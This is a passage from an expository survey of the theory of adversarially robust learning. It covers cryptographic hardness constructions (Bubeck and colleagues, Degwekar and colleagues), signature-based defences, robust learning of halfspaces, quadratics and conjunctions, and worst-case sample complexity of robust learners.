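| Three points | −1.73 (1/6), 0 (2/3), +1.73 (1/6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

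The two-point and three-point distributions have no values in common, but telling them apart by their moments (averages of powers) requires the fourth moment. The points are the zeros of consecutive Hermite polynomials, a standard family in numerical integration. Polynomials of higher degree give distributions that match the normal distribution in any number of moments, but when $m$ moments match, the smallest gap between the points of the two distributions is only about $1/\sqrt m$. Bubeck and colleagues also blur the points slightly, so that every value has some probability.

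They then hide these patterns in $d$ dimensions by choosing $k$ secret directions at right angles to each other. Along each secret direction, inputs of one class follow the first pattern and inputs of the other class follow the second. Along the remaining directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along each one and taking a majority vote. Typical inputs of the two classes differ along most of the $k$ directions, so they lie at least about $\sqrt{k/m}$ apart, and the vote withstands perturbations of that order.

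A learner without the secret directions must find them through averages. In high dimension, almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to the secret ones, so a measurement along it picks up mostly Gaussian noise and only a trace of the pattern. The pattern's first $m$ moments also match those of the noise. Each query can therefore detect the pattern for only a tiny fraction of the exponentially many possible secret subspaces. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the learner needs exponentially many queries even if $\tau$ is exponentially small, a precision that no practical number of examples could provide. By the theorem above, on the order of $d$ examples suffice for a learner with unlimited time.

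So far the task is hard even without an adversary. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a small $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can then read the label from this number. An adversary with $\varepsilon$ above $\rho$ can set the number to 0 on every input, so the learner must again find the hidden pattern. Adding such a number to the invented task with the secret subset and noisy labels would also make ordinary learning trivial and leave robust learning as hard as before.

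The statistical query model excludes some useful algorithms. For example, solving linear equations finds the secret subset when the labels are correct, although no efficient statistical query algorithm can. In 2018 the only known exceptions involved linear equations over finite fields. The hidden pattern in Bubeck and colleagues' task consists of real numbers, so they expected the task to be hard for every algorithm, but they could not prove it. The task also tolerates only small perturbations, with a radius that is constant or grows slightly more slowly than $\sqrt{\log d}$, while the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$.

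### Pseudorandom strings

A few months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed both limitations with a simpler construction. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one.

Suppose the inputs are 1,000-bit strings. In one class the strings are truly random, and in the other a generator produces them from 500-bit seeds. The generator can produce at most $2^{500}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings, and each string it produces has fewer than $2^{469}$ strings within 100 bit flips. Fewer than one random string in two billion is therefore within 100 flips of a generated one. A classifier that labels an input "generated" whenever it is within 50 flips of a generated string is almost perfectly robust against an adversary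 who may flip any 50 bits.

Running this classifier could require trying $2^{500}$ seeds. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing, with or without an adversary. The example adds another possible reason for failure to their earlier list, which is that a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to run.

The construction needs a generator with a *trapdoor*, a secret key that makes generated strings recognisable, to produce a classifier that someone could run but not find. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator has a trapdoor and works with remainders after division by $N = pq$ (here $N$ is not the length of the list), where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The seed fixes a starting square modulo $N$. At each step the generator takes the square root that is itself a square modulo $N$, then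 outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even.

If $p = 7$ and $q = 11$, then $N = 77$, and starting at 4 leads to 9, because $9^2 = 81$ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77. The next numbers are 25, 16 and 4 again, and the output is 1100. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can find these roots easily. In the classification task, one class consists of seeds followed by the generator's output, and the other consists of random strings. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can run the generator from the seed and compare its output with the rest of the string.

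Everyone else must solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result depends on the *quadratic residuosity assumption*, which says that without $p$ and $q$ no efficient algorithm can reliably recognise squares modulo $N$ among numbers that pass a simple preliminary test. An efficient method for factoring $N$ would make the assumption false. Under this assumption, every efficient learner stays close to chance on some task in the family, although a learner with unlimited time could succeed with about as many examples as the key has bits. Here too, adding a bit that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

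### No efficient classifier, or one that nobody can learn efficiently

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the classifier in the trapdoor construction is efficient only against a constant number of bit flips. The key lets its holder check an intact string but not repair a damaged one, so after a few flips the classifier must try every set of positions that the adversary might have changed. A 1,000-bit string has 166 million such sets for 3 flips and about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ for 10. Whether any efficient classifier for this task can tolerate more flips seems to depend on open questions in computational number theory.

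Degwekar and colleagues combine an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a receiver can undo a limited number of errors, with a *pseudorandom function* $F_k$, which assigns a bit to every string $x$. Anyone with the key $k$ can compute these bits, but they look like coin flips to everyone else. One class consists of encoded pairs $(x, F_k(x))$, and the other of encoded pairs with the wrong bit, $(x, 1 - F_k(x))$. Someone with $k$ can classify an input by decoding it, which corrects errors in up to an eighth of all bits, and then checking whether the pair contains the right bit. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists, but learning one from examples would require learning to predict $F_k$. Ordinary learning is easy because each input also includes the label as an extra bit, which is not protected by the code.

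Degwekar and colleagues construct a task with no efficient robust classifier by replacing $F_k$ with a fixed function that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance, even with prior knowledge of the function. A randomly chosen function works, so this result needs no cryptographic assumption, but generating the examples then requires computing the same infeasible function. A second version, based on a one-way permutation (a reshuffling of strings that is easy to compute and hard to undo), has examples that are easy to generate.

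In these tasks the adversary only removes the part of the input that gives away the label, and what remains was already infeasible to learn. Degwekar and colleagues also give a task in which the perturbations themselves create the difficulty. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other contains the same codewords with every bit flipped. Without noise, a learner can separate the classes by solving linear equations, and can even generate new examples. The adversary flips a few bits at random, which turns the task into learning parity with noise.

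An efficient robust classifier for this task uses a secret set of short checks. Each check adds up the bits at a small, odd number of positions. The sum is even for every codeword and odd for every codeword with all its bits flipped. Each position occurs in few checks, so an adversary with a limited number of flips can change the results of at most a third of them, and a majority vote still gives the right class. The short checks are hard to find. The learner can work out many other checks from the examples, but a typical one involves about half of all positions, so even a few random flips make its result useless.

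The amount of noise decides which kind of hardness applies:

| Task | Efficient robust classifier | Flipped bits tolerated | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trapdoor generator | exists, infeasible to learn | a constant number | quadratic residuosity |
| Pseudorandom function in a code | exists, infeasible to learn | an eighth of all bits | one-way functions exist |
| Unpredictable function in a code | none | an eighth, by an inefficient classifier | none |
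| Random code, light noise | exists, infeasible to learn | of order $\sqrt d$ | parity with noise is hard |
| Random code, heavy noise | none | a tenth, by an inefficient classifier | parity with noise is hard, even after unlimited study of the code |

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and the minimal assumption of modern cryptography is that such functions exist. A variant of the random-code task that replaces bits with larger numbers is hard in the same way for perturbations measured in the maximum norm.

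### Hard tasks would yield cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a classifier with 90% robust accuracy exists for a two-class task, but a single efficient adversary limits every efficiently learned classifier to 60% or less, then one-way functions exist.

The proof concerns the distributions of the two classes after the adversary has perturbed them. The robust classifier still tells them apart, so they are very different distributions. No efficient algorithm can do the same, because it would amount to an efficiently learned classifier with more than 60% accuracy. An older theorem in cryptography shows that any such pair yields a one-way function, provided that an efficient procedure can generate both distributions. The proof also works with other percentages that meet a condition given in the paper, such as 95% for the robust classifier and a limit of 75% for efficient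 learners.

The task yields a form of public-key encryption under two further conditions. The sender must be able to generate fresh examples, and the receiver must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. To send a bit, the sender draws an example of the corresponding class and perturbs it as the adversary would. The receiver decrypts it with the robust classifier. The second condition may be impossible to meet when the task arises naturally.

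Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either an efficient learner finds a robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new tool. They would find it very surprising if natural tasks such as image classification produced public-key encryption, or even one-way functions. They therefore offer the optimistic reading that an efficient algorithm exists for such tasks but nobody has found it yet.

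The converse requires a universal adversary, one that perturbs the input without looking at the classifier and still fools every efficient learner. This limits its relevance to images, because gradient attacks on image classifiers are tailored to one network. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against tailored attacks would also give one-way functions. They can turn tailored attacks into a universal one, but it runs longer than the classifiers it fools, so it is not enough for the proof.

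In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss later studied how much more computation a universal attack needs. Their attacker sends a batch of inputs, which need not be small perturbations, and the defender may flag inputs that look suspicious. They prove that every classification task learnable with modest resources has either an attack of size about $S$ (measured in circuit elements) that fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt S$, or a defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt S$, and possibly both. In the first case, an attacker with $10^{12}$ elements would fool every defender with well under a million.

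Gluch and colleagues compare this with the win-win result of 2019. They regard either outcome as good news, because if a universal attack existed, defenders would at least know to stop trying at that level of resources. The guarantees are modest, though. For one choice of constants, the attack makes defenders err on 10% of the batch, while their flagging rate stays within one percentage point of the rate on natural inputs. The defence may err on up to 25% of an attacker's batch. For generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct an example with neither an attack nor a defence at slightly less than a quadratic gap.

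### Do photographs resemble these tasks?

People recognise photographs despite small changes to the pixels. Bubeck and colleagues and Degwekar and colleagues both take this as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. Degwekar and colleagues add that these classifiers seem to be efficient, since a brain runs them. The evidence is imperfect because some adversarial images do fool people and nobody can run a gradient attack on a human visual system, but it still supports the view that an efficient robust classifier for photographs exists.

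Human vision is much weaker evidence that a robust classifier can be learned than that one exists. Someone who holds the key can also classify pseudorandom strings robustly and easily, but this doesn't help anyone who has only the examples. Human vision comes from evolution followed by years of experience, and a program that starts from 50,000 labelled photographs has neither. The robustness of human vision is therefore compatible with the hypothesis that learning a robust classifier from such data is infeasible.

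The robust accuracy that networks already reach is better evidence. In the constructed tasks, an efficient learner does no better than guessing under attack. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% robust accuracy, while Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% using plain adversarial training with early stopping. Classifying photographs robustly is clearly not hard in the extreme sense of the theorems, but none of these results rules out that closing the remaining gap to human performance is hard.

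The hardness in these constructions also comes from elements added on purpose, such as a secret key or a hidden subspace, and nobody has found a cryptographic problem in photographs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a cryptographic lower bound for learning is only as strong as its assumption and the distribution that the scheme generates.

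Nobody has proved that robust learning is computationally hard for natural distributions, either. Bubeck and colleagues call this the most important open question for their thesis, and they note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like. Even under the optimistic reading of the win-win result, robust learning could be impractical. In these theorems, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is bounded by some fixed power of the input size. For $d = 3072$, a running time of $d^5$ is $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ steps. A running time of $d^{10}$ also counts as efficient, but it is more than $10^{34}$ steps, too many for anyone to run.

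The answer is now largely known for one well-behaved distribution, the standard Gaussian. Lange and colleagues study Euclidean perturbations of such data and consider all classifiers for which at most a share $Kr$ of the data lies within distance $r$ of the decision boundary, for every $r$. An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the classifier, which matches the accuracy of the best classifier in this class. The result can be far from robust, because the polynomial may change sign close to a large share of the inputs. Limiting how much the polynomial varies within $\varepsilon$ of each input is the obvious fix, but computing that variation is NP-hard.

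Lange and colleagues avoid the computation by giving the polynomial one extra variable $a$, so that it becomes $Q(x, a)$, with $Q(x, 0)$ as the prediction. They require that $Q$ rise at least as fast in $a$ as in any direction of $x$:

$$\lVert \nabla_x Q(x,a)\rVert_2 \le \frac{\partial Q(x,a)}{\partial a}.$$

Consider a path from $(x, \varepsilon)$ to $(x', 0)$, where $x'$ is any point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Along this path $a$ falls by $\varepsilon$ while $x$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so $Q$ cannot increase. Hence $Q(x', 0) \le Q(x, \varepsilon)$, and by the same argument $Q(x', 0) \ge Q(x, -\varepsilon)$. The difference between $Q(x, \varepsilon)$ and $Q(x, -\varepsilon)$ therefore limits what an adversary can do to the prediction, and the learner can keep its average small without ever searching for an attack. (The actual algorithm relaxes the requirement slightly and smooths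 the polynomial.)

If $K\varepsilon$ is at most about $\alpha$, the running time is $d^{K^2/\alpha^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms that are only required to be accurate, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) had earlier given a robust learner for linear classifiers on a wider family of distributions.

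The result limits how far the constructions of 2018 and 2019 generalise. If the data are Gaussian and the boundary is smooth enough, an efficient learner that can match a class of robust functions can do so with a robust classifier. The result does not cover the task of Bubeck and colleagues, whose data are not Gaussian but cannot be distinguished from Gaussian data by an algorithm that works with averages. Photographs are not Gaussian either. The running time is also far from practical, since for $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 10\%$ the exponent is about 100 before the logarithmic factors.

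### Hardness as an obstacle to attackers

Computational limits also apply to the adversary. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be safe in practice if its adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. Cryptography relies on the same idea, since an attacker with unlimited time could break any encryption that uses a short key for long messages.

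Their construction starts from any task with an accurate but vulnerable classifier, where the adversary may change a limited number of entries of the input. They attach a digital signature to every input, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a signing key can produce. The new classifier reports tampering if the signature is invalid and otherwise passes the input to the old classifier. An attacker who changes the input needs a valid signature for the changed version, which is infeasible to forge. An attacker with unlimited time could find one by trying all signatures, and because signatures are short, replacing one uses little of the allowed perturbation.

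The classifier also needs the key for verifying signatures, but an ordinary learner receives only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a fresh pair of keys for every example and include the verification key in the input. To stop the attacker from replacing this key, they encode it with an error-correcting code, so that turning one valid encoded key into another takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

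Some classifiers cannot refuse to answer. For example, a car has to decide what a traffic sign shows even if the image looks suspicious. For classifiers like this, Garg and colleagues construct a two-class task and a classifier whose robust error is almost zero against efficient attackers and about 50% against unlimited ones. They also show that if the data can be generated efficiently, any noticeable gap between the success rates of efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some NP problems are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

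Photographs don't carry signatures, and attackers can currently fool image classifiers easily, as the ten-step attack on Yang and colleagues' network showed. An earlier theorem that Garg and colleagues cite gives an efficient attack when the entries of an input are independent and the adversary may change a small share of them. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers. Their result suggests that methods that certify robustness could aim to rule out only the adversarial examples an attacker could find, whereas until then they had to rule out every one within the radius.

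## 2019–2020: which simple classifiers can be trained robustly in reasonable time

Researchers designed the hard tasks of 2018 and 2019 to defeat the learner, so these tasks don't show how hard robust learning is for standard families of classifiers. The simplest such family is *halfspaces*, the linear classifiers that label an input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. In 2019 and 2020, several groups worked out when an algorithm can find a robust halfspace in polynomial time, and what changes for slightly richer families.

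### The margin condition

For a halfspace, checking robustness at one input takes a single division instead of a search through the perturbation set. If the adversary may add any vector of norm at most $\varepsilon$, the worst choice lowers the score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. Here $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the *dual norm*, the largest value of $w\cdot u$ over all vectors $u$ of norm at most 1. The halfspace therefore withstands every allowed perturbation of $x$ exactly when

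$$\frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\lVert w\rVert_*} > \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the *margin* of $x$. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves this for every $\ell_p$ norm. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, which is why $\lVert w\rVert_1$ appeared in the robust error for the two Gaussian classes. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

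A linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 1)$ gives the input $x = (0.5, -0.4, 0.3)$, whose label is $+1$, a score of $1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7$. Since $\lVert w\rVert_1 = 4$, the margin in the maximum norm is $1.7/4 = 0.425$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the worst perturbation moves $x$ to $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$, and the score of $0.1$ still has the right sign. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, it moves $x$ to $(0.05, 0.05, -0.15)$, where the score is $-0.1$ and the attack succeeds.

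The halfspace $w' = (1, 0, 0)$, which uses only the first number, has a margin of 0.5 on the same input, so it is more robust than $w$. In the Euclidean norm, $w$ is more robust, with a margin of $1.7/\sqrt6 \approx 0.69$ compared with 0.5 for $w'$. Classifiers that rely on few numbers tend to be more robust against an adversary who can shift every number at once.

### Halfspaces with clean labels or random noise

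Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct on all the data. If two weight vectors are robustly correct on every training example, so is any average of the two, which means the solutions form a convex set. The ellipsoid method, a standard optimisation algorithm, can search such a set. It keeps a region that must contain a solution and tests the region's centre. If the centre fails, an attack on a training example yields a perturbed input $z$ that the centre misclassifies. Every solution classifies $z$ correctly, so the algorithm can discard the weight vectors in the region that misclassify it.

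*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for the maximum norm. Montasser and colleagues extended the result to any perturbation set with an efficient *separation oracle*, a procedure that either confirms that a point belongs to the set or returns a hyperplane that separates the point from the set. The set need not be convex, because a halfspace that classifies all of its points correctly also classifies every point between them correctly. Small rotations of an image would qualify, for example, given such an oracle. Montasser and colleagues also proved a near-converse, that any efficient method for computing the robust error of halfspaces on single examples can be used to build an approximate separation oracle.

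The number of examples needed is not an obstacle here. For any data distribution, if the perturbation set has the same convex, symmetric shape around every input, on the order of $d/\alpha^2$ examples are enough to bring every halfspace's robust error on the training set within $\alpha$ of its true robust error.

Real labels contain mistakes. In the mildest noise model, each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta < \tfrac12$, and the underlying halfspace is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ on the whole distribution. The usual hinge loss, which is zero for margins above $\varepsilon$ and grows linearly as the margin falls below it, is then a poor training objective. An input far on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss when its label is right but a large loss when its label is wrong, so its expected loss grows with its distance from the boundary.

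Montasser and colleagues fix this by tilting the loss. With $\eta = 0.1$, the loss falls with a slope of about 0.9 below $\varepsilon$ and keeps falling above it with a slope of about 0.1. For an input well on the correct side, nine labels in ten are right, and each lowers the loss by 0.1 per unit of extra margin. The one wrong label raises it by 0.9, so the two effects cancel almost exactly. The tilted loss is still convex, so a variant of gradient descent can minimise it.

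For inputs in the unit ball of the chosen $\ell_p$ norm, this brings the learned halfspace's robust error, measured against the noisy labels, down to $\eta + \alpha$. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $1/\alpha$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-2\eta)$. The guarantee holds at radius $(1-c)\varepsilon$ for any constant $c > 0$, but not at the full $\varepsilon$.

### Halfspaces with arbitrary noise

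Wrong labels may also follow a pattern, or no halfspace may fit the data well. The learner can then only try to come close to OPT, the lowest robust error that any halfspace achieves at radius $\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) study this problem in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* for *proper* learners, which must output a halfspace. Reaching OPT $+\ \alpha$ at the same radius is intractable for the Euclidean and maximum norms, so they relax the goal in two ways. The learned halfspace has to be robust only at radius $(1-\nu)\varepsilon$, and its robust error may be as high as $(1+\delta)\,\text{OPT} + \alpha$.

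The algorithm uses an older method that updates its halfspace after each mistake, counting a correct answer with too small a margin as a mistake. If some halfspace has margin $\varepsilon$ on every example the method sees, the method makes at most $M$ mistakes before it reaches a good halfspace. Noisy examples would break this guarantee, so the algorithm picks a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong and feeds it to the method, guessing that the best halfspace gets it right. The best halfspace has error OPT, so as long as the current halfspace's error exceeds $(1+\delta)$ OPT, the best halfspace gets at least a share $\delta/(1+\delta)$ of the current halfspace's mistakes right. With $\delta = 0.1$, each guess is correct with probability at least 1/11. A run succeeds if all its guesses are correct, and the algorithm repeats runs until such a run is likely to have occurred.

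The number of repetitions is exponential in $M$, and $M$ depends on the norm. For the Euclidean norm it is of order $1/(\nu\varepsilon)^2$, and for the maximum norm it is $\log d$ times as large. With $\nu = \delta = 0.1$, the running times are

$$2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}\,\text{poly}(d/\alpha) \quad\text{and}\quad d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}\,\text{poly}(1/\alpha)$$

for the Euclidean and the maximum norm respectively, with inputs scaled to the unit ball of the norm. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 3072$, leaving out the constants in the exponents, the first factors are about $10^{30}$ and $10^{349}$. Nobody could run either algorithm at that radius, although both take polynomial time in $d$ once $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

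Proper learners cannot do much better. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for some small constant $\nu$, no proper learner for the maximum norm gets within a factor of 1.5 of OPT with an exponent of $d$ that grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that it takes exponential time to tell satisfiable logical formulas of a standard type from formulas in which every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses. The bound does not rule out a faster learner that gives up more of the radius, such as 90%, or one that only gets within a factor of 2 of OPT. For the Euclidean norm, the same three researchers had proved nearly matching bounds in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019). Both papers leave open whether learners that may output something other than a halfspace could be much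 faster.

### Quadratic classifiers

A *polynomial threshold function* labels an input by the sign of a polynomial. Halfspaces are the degree-one case. A degree-two polynomial can contain products of two input numbers, so it can express the secret-subset rule for two positions, which is the sign of $x_i x_j$. Without an adversary or noise, degree-two classifiers are as easy to learn as halfspaces, because a quadratic is linear in its coefficients. For $d = 3072$, a quadratic has about 4.7 million coefficients.

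An adversary makes the case of degree two much harder. Against a linear score, the best shift of each number depends only on the sign of its weight. In a quadratic, the best shift of one number depends on the shifts of the others. Suppose the adversary wants to maximise

$$-z_1z_2 - z_2z_3 - z_1z_3$$

with each $z_i$ between $-1$ and $1$. Every pair should have opposite signs, but three numbers cannot all differ in sign, so the best value is 1. With thousands of numbers and arbitrary coefficients, finding the best compromise is NP-hard.

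Awasthi and colleagues get around this by allowing the attack to exceed its perturbation limit. They replace each $z_i$ with a vector of length at most 1 and each product with an inner product, which gives a problem that a computer can solve efficiently. In the example, three vectors at angles of 120 degrees give a value of 1.5. Projecting the vectors onto a random Gaussian direction turns them back into numbers and keeps the expected value of the quadratic at 1.5. Some of these numbers will be larger than 1, but the largest of the $d$ numbers is rarely above a constant times $\sqrt{\log d}$.

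The resulting attack either finds an adversarial example within $O(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d})$ or certifies that none exists within $\varepsilon$. Using this attack in the ellipsoid method gives a polynomial-time learner. If some quadratic classifier has zero robust error at radius $\varepsilon$, the learner finds one with robust error at most $\alpha$ at a radius smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. For CIFAR-10's dimension, this factor is around 3 or 4 if the constant is close to 1.

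Unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely, any efficient proper learner must lose some factor in the radius. Checking one quadratic at one point is hard, but a learner might choose a different quadratic that is easy to check. To rule this out, Awasthi and colleagues construct on the order of $d^2$ labelled points that force every robust quadratic to be close to a given one. The lost factor is the square root of the best achievable approximation ratio for the underlying optimisation problem. Their learner is optimal if the best known ratio, $\log d$, cannot be improved, but hardness has been proven only for some smaller power of $\log d$. At the full radius, if NP ≠ RP, no efficient proper learner can achieve even a robust error just below 1/4.

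The norm matters here too. Maximising a quadratic over a Euclidean ball is a standard problem that can be solved efficiently, and the learning theorem of Awasthi and colleagues also holds for other norms whenever the attack can be computed efficiently.

### Conjunctions and the two definitions of robust error

All the results so far count an error when a perturbed input gets a different label from the original input. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) prefer to count an error when the classifier disagrees with the true function at the perturbed input. They study *monotone conjunctions*, rules that answer 1 if all the bits in some fixed set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may flip a limited number of bits.

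About one in a trillion uniformly random strings satisfies a conjunction of 40 positions. An adversary allowed to flip 20 bits can make a string satisfy it whenever at least 20 of those 40 bits are already 1, which is true of 56% of strings.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error, label of the original input | Robust error, true function at the perturbed input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true conjunction | 0 | 56% | 0 |
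| Always 0 | one in a trillion | one in a trillion | 56% |

Under the first definition, a learner should ignore the true rule and always answer 0. Under the second, it has to identify the rule, but a million random examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0, so another conjunction on 40 different positions would fit them equally well. The adversary can make the two rules disagree on about 81% of strings, because it only has to make a string satisfy one of them. Any classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 40% against one of the two rules.

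Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, under the uniform distribution, polynomially many random examples are enough to learn conjunctions robustly if the number of flips is at most of order $\log d$, but too few if it grows faster. A short conjunction produces enough examples with label 1 for the learner to identify it exactly. If it has 10 positions, for instance, about 40 of 41,000 examples have label 1, and any position that is 0 in one of those 40 cannot belong to the conjunction. A conjunction much longer than the number of flips is almost never satisfied, even after an attack.

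The positive result holds for every distribution in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. Without such a condition, a single flip can defeat the learner. Suppose the first two bits of every string are equal, and the label is one of them. The learner cannot tell which one from examples, but flipping either bit makes the two rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every class of functions except trivial ones with at most two members. Under the definition that uses the original label, this problem has no robust classifier, because strings starting with 00 and 11 can both become 01.

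These limits apply to learning from random examples, however much computing time the learner has. A learner that can choose which strings to have labeled needs only $d$ labels to identify a conjunction. It starts from the string of all 1s, whose label is 1, and sets one bit at a time to 0. We can infer little about CIFAR-10 from the conflict in the table, because the two definitions nearly coincide there.

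### Hardness from robustness and hardness from noise

| Task | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfspaces, clean labels | efficient | efficient |
| Halfspaces, random label noise | efficient | efficient, at a slightly smaller radius |
| Halfspaces, arbitrary noise | hard | proper learners need time exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Quadratics, clean labels, maximum norm | efficient | hard for proper learners at the full radius |
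| Conjunctions, uniform strings, many flips | efficient | too few examples, if the true function is the standard |

Robustly learning halfspaces with arbitrary noise is hard mostly because ordinary learning is already intractable in this setting, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Robust learning is easier in one respect, because the learner competes only with halfspaces that have a margin, and for a fixed margin the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In the Euclidean norm, the computational lower bound also holds for a learner that only needs ordinary error close to the best *robust* error, so the adversary cannot be the cause of that hardness. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave the same question open for the maximum norm, so part of the extra computation in that norm may come from robustness itself.

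The adversary makes quadratic classifiers hard to learn robustly, since the labels have no noise and ordinary learning is easy. Unlike the cryptographic tasks, this example uses a natural family of classifiers, but the hardness result still depends on requiring the learner to output a quadratic classifier.

Later work has made the restriction to proper learners look more significant. Lange and colleagues' robust learner for Gaussian data outputs the sign of a smoothed polynomial, tolerates arbitrary noise and covers halfspaces. Montasser (2026) shows in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that, with clean labels, a learner with an efficient routine for RERM can learn robustly and efficiently by taking a vote among several robust minimizers. For quadratics in the maximum norm, solving RERM is itself the obstacle, so an efficient learner would have to avoid solving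 it exactly.

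## 2019–2026: the number of samples a robust learner needs in the worst case

The results on halfspaces, quadratics and conjunctions each concern one family of classifiers. A more general question is how many examples a robust learner needs for an arbitrary family, arbitrary perturbation sets and the worst data distribution. Theorists have long known the answer for ordinary learning up to constant or logarithmic factors, but the best general upper bound for robust learning stayed exponentially larger from 2019 until August 2026.

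### Worst-case sample complexity

The setting is a class of classifiers with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and a perturbation set for every input. A learner succeeds if the robust error of its output is at most $\alpha$ above that of the best classifier in the class. The worst-case sample complexity is the smallest number $n$ of training examples with which some learner succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ on every data distribution. The learner is allowed to fail with probability $\delta$ because, for example, its training examples may be unrepresentative.

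In the *realizable* setting, some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, so the labels may be noisy or the class may fit the data badly. Unlike a *proper* learner, an *improper* one may output a function outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members.

The *VC dimension* $v$ is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the plane, a straight line can split three points in all eight ways if they don't lie on one line, but it can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways. Halfspaces in the plane therefore have $v = 3$. In $d$ dimensions they have $v = d+1$, or $v = d$ if the boundary must pass through the origin.

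Without an adversary, the sample complexity is of order

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}\ \text{ (realizable)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}\ \text{ (agnostic)}.$$

A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors comes close to both rates. This learner is proper, so improper learners can only slightly reduce the number of samples needed for ordinary learning.

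### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

The robust counterpart of this rule is RERM. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that there is a class with $v = 1$ on which RERM and every other proper learner can fail.

To see why, take $3n$ inputs far enough apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier in the class answers $+1$ everywhere except at $n$ isolated points, where it answers $-1$. These points lie in the perturbation sets of $n$ different inputs, one in each, and are never the inputs themselves. The class has one such classifier for every choice of $n$ inputs, and no two classifiers answer $-1$ at the same point.

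This class cannot label two points in all four ways. That would require one classifier that labels both points $-1$ and another that labels only the first point $-1$, so the two would share a flaw.

Now suppose the data are spread evenly over $2n$ of the inputs, all with label $+1$. The classifier whose flaws lie near the other $n$ inputs has zero robust error. A learner with $n$ examples has seen at most $n$ of the $2n$ inputs and cannot tell which of the unseen inputs belong to the distribution. If it is proper, it must choose a classifier with flaws near $n$ inputs. It can avoid the inputs it has seen, but at least half of the unseen ones also belong to the distribution. On average, at least $n/2$ of the flaws therefore lie near inputs in the distribution, so the average robust error is at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a robust error above 1/8 with probability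 at least 1/7.

More than $n$ examples would help with this particular class, but Montasser and colleagues also combine such classes for all values of $n$ into one class, still with $v = 1$, for which no number of examples is enough. The result also covers adversarial training, if the network is treated as the class, because the output still belongs to the class when a smooth loss replaces the error count.

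An improper learner can answer $+1$ everywhere on these distributions and never err. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring the learner to return a flawed classifier, even though the data contain enough information for a robust one.

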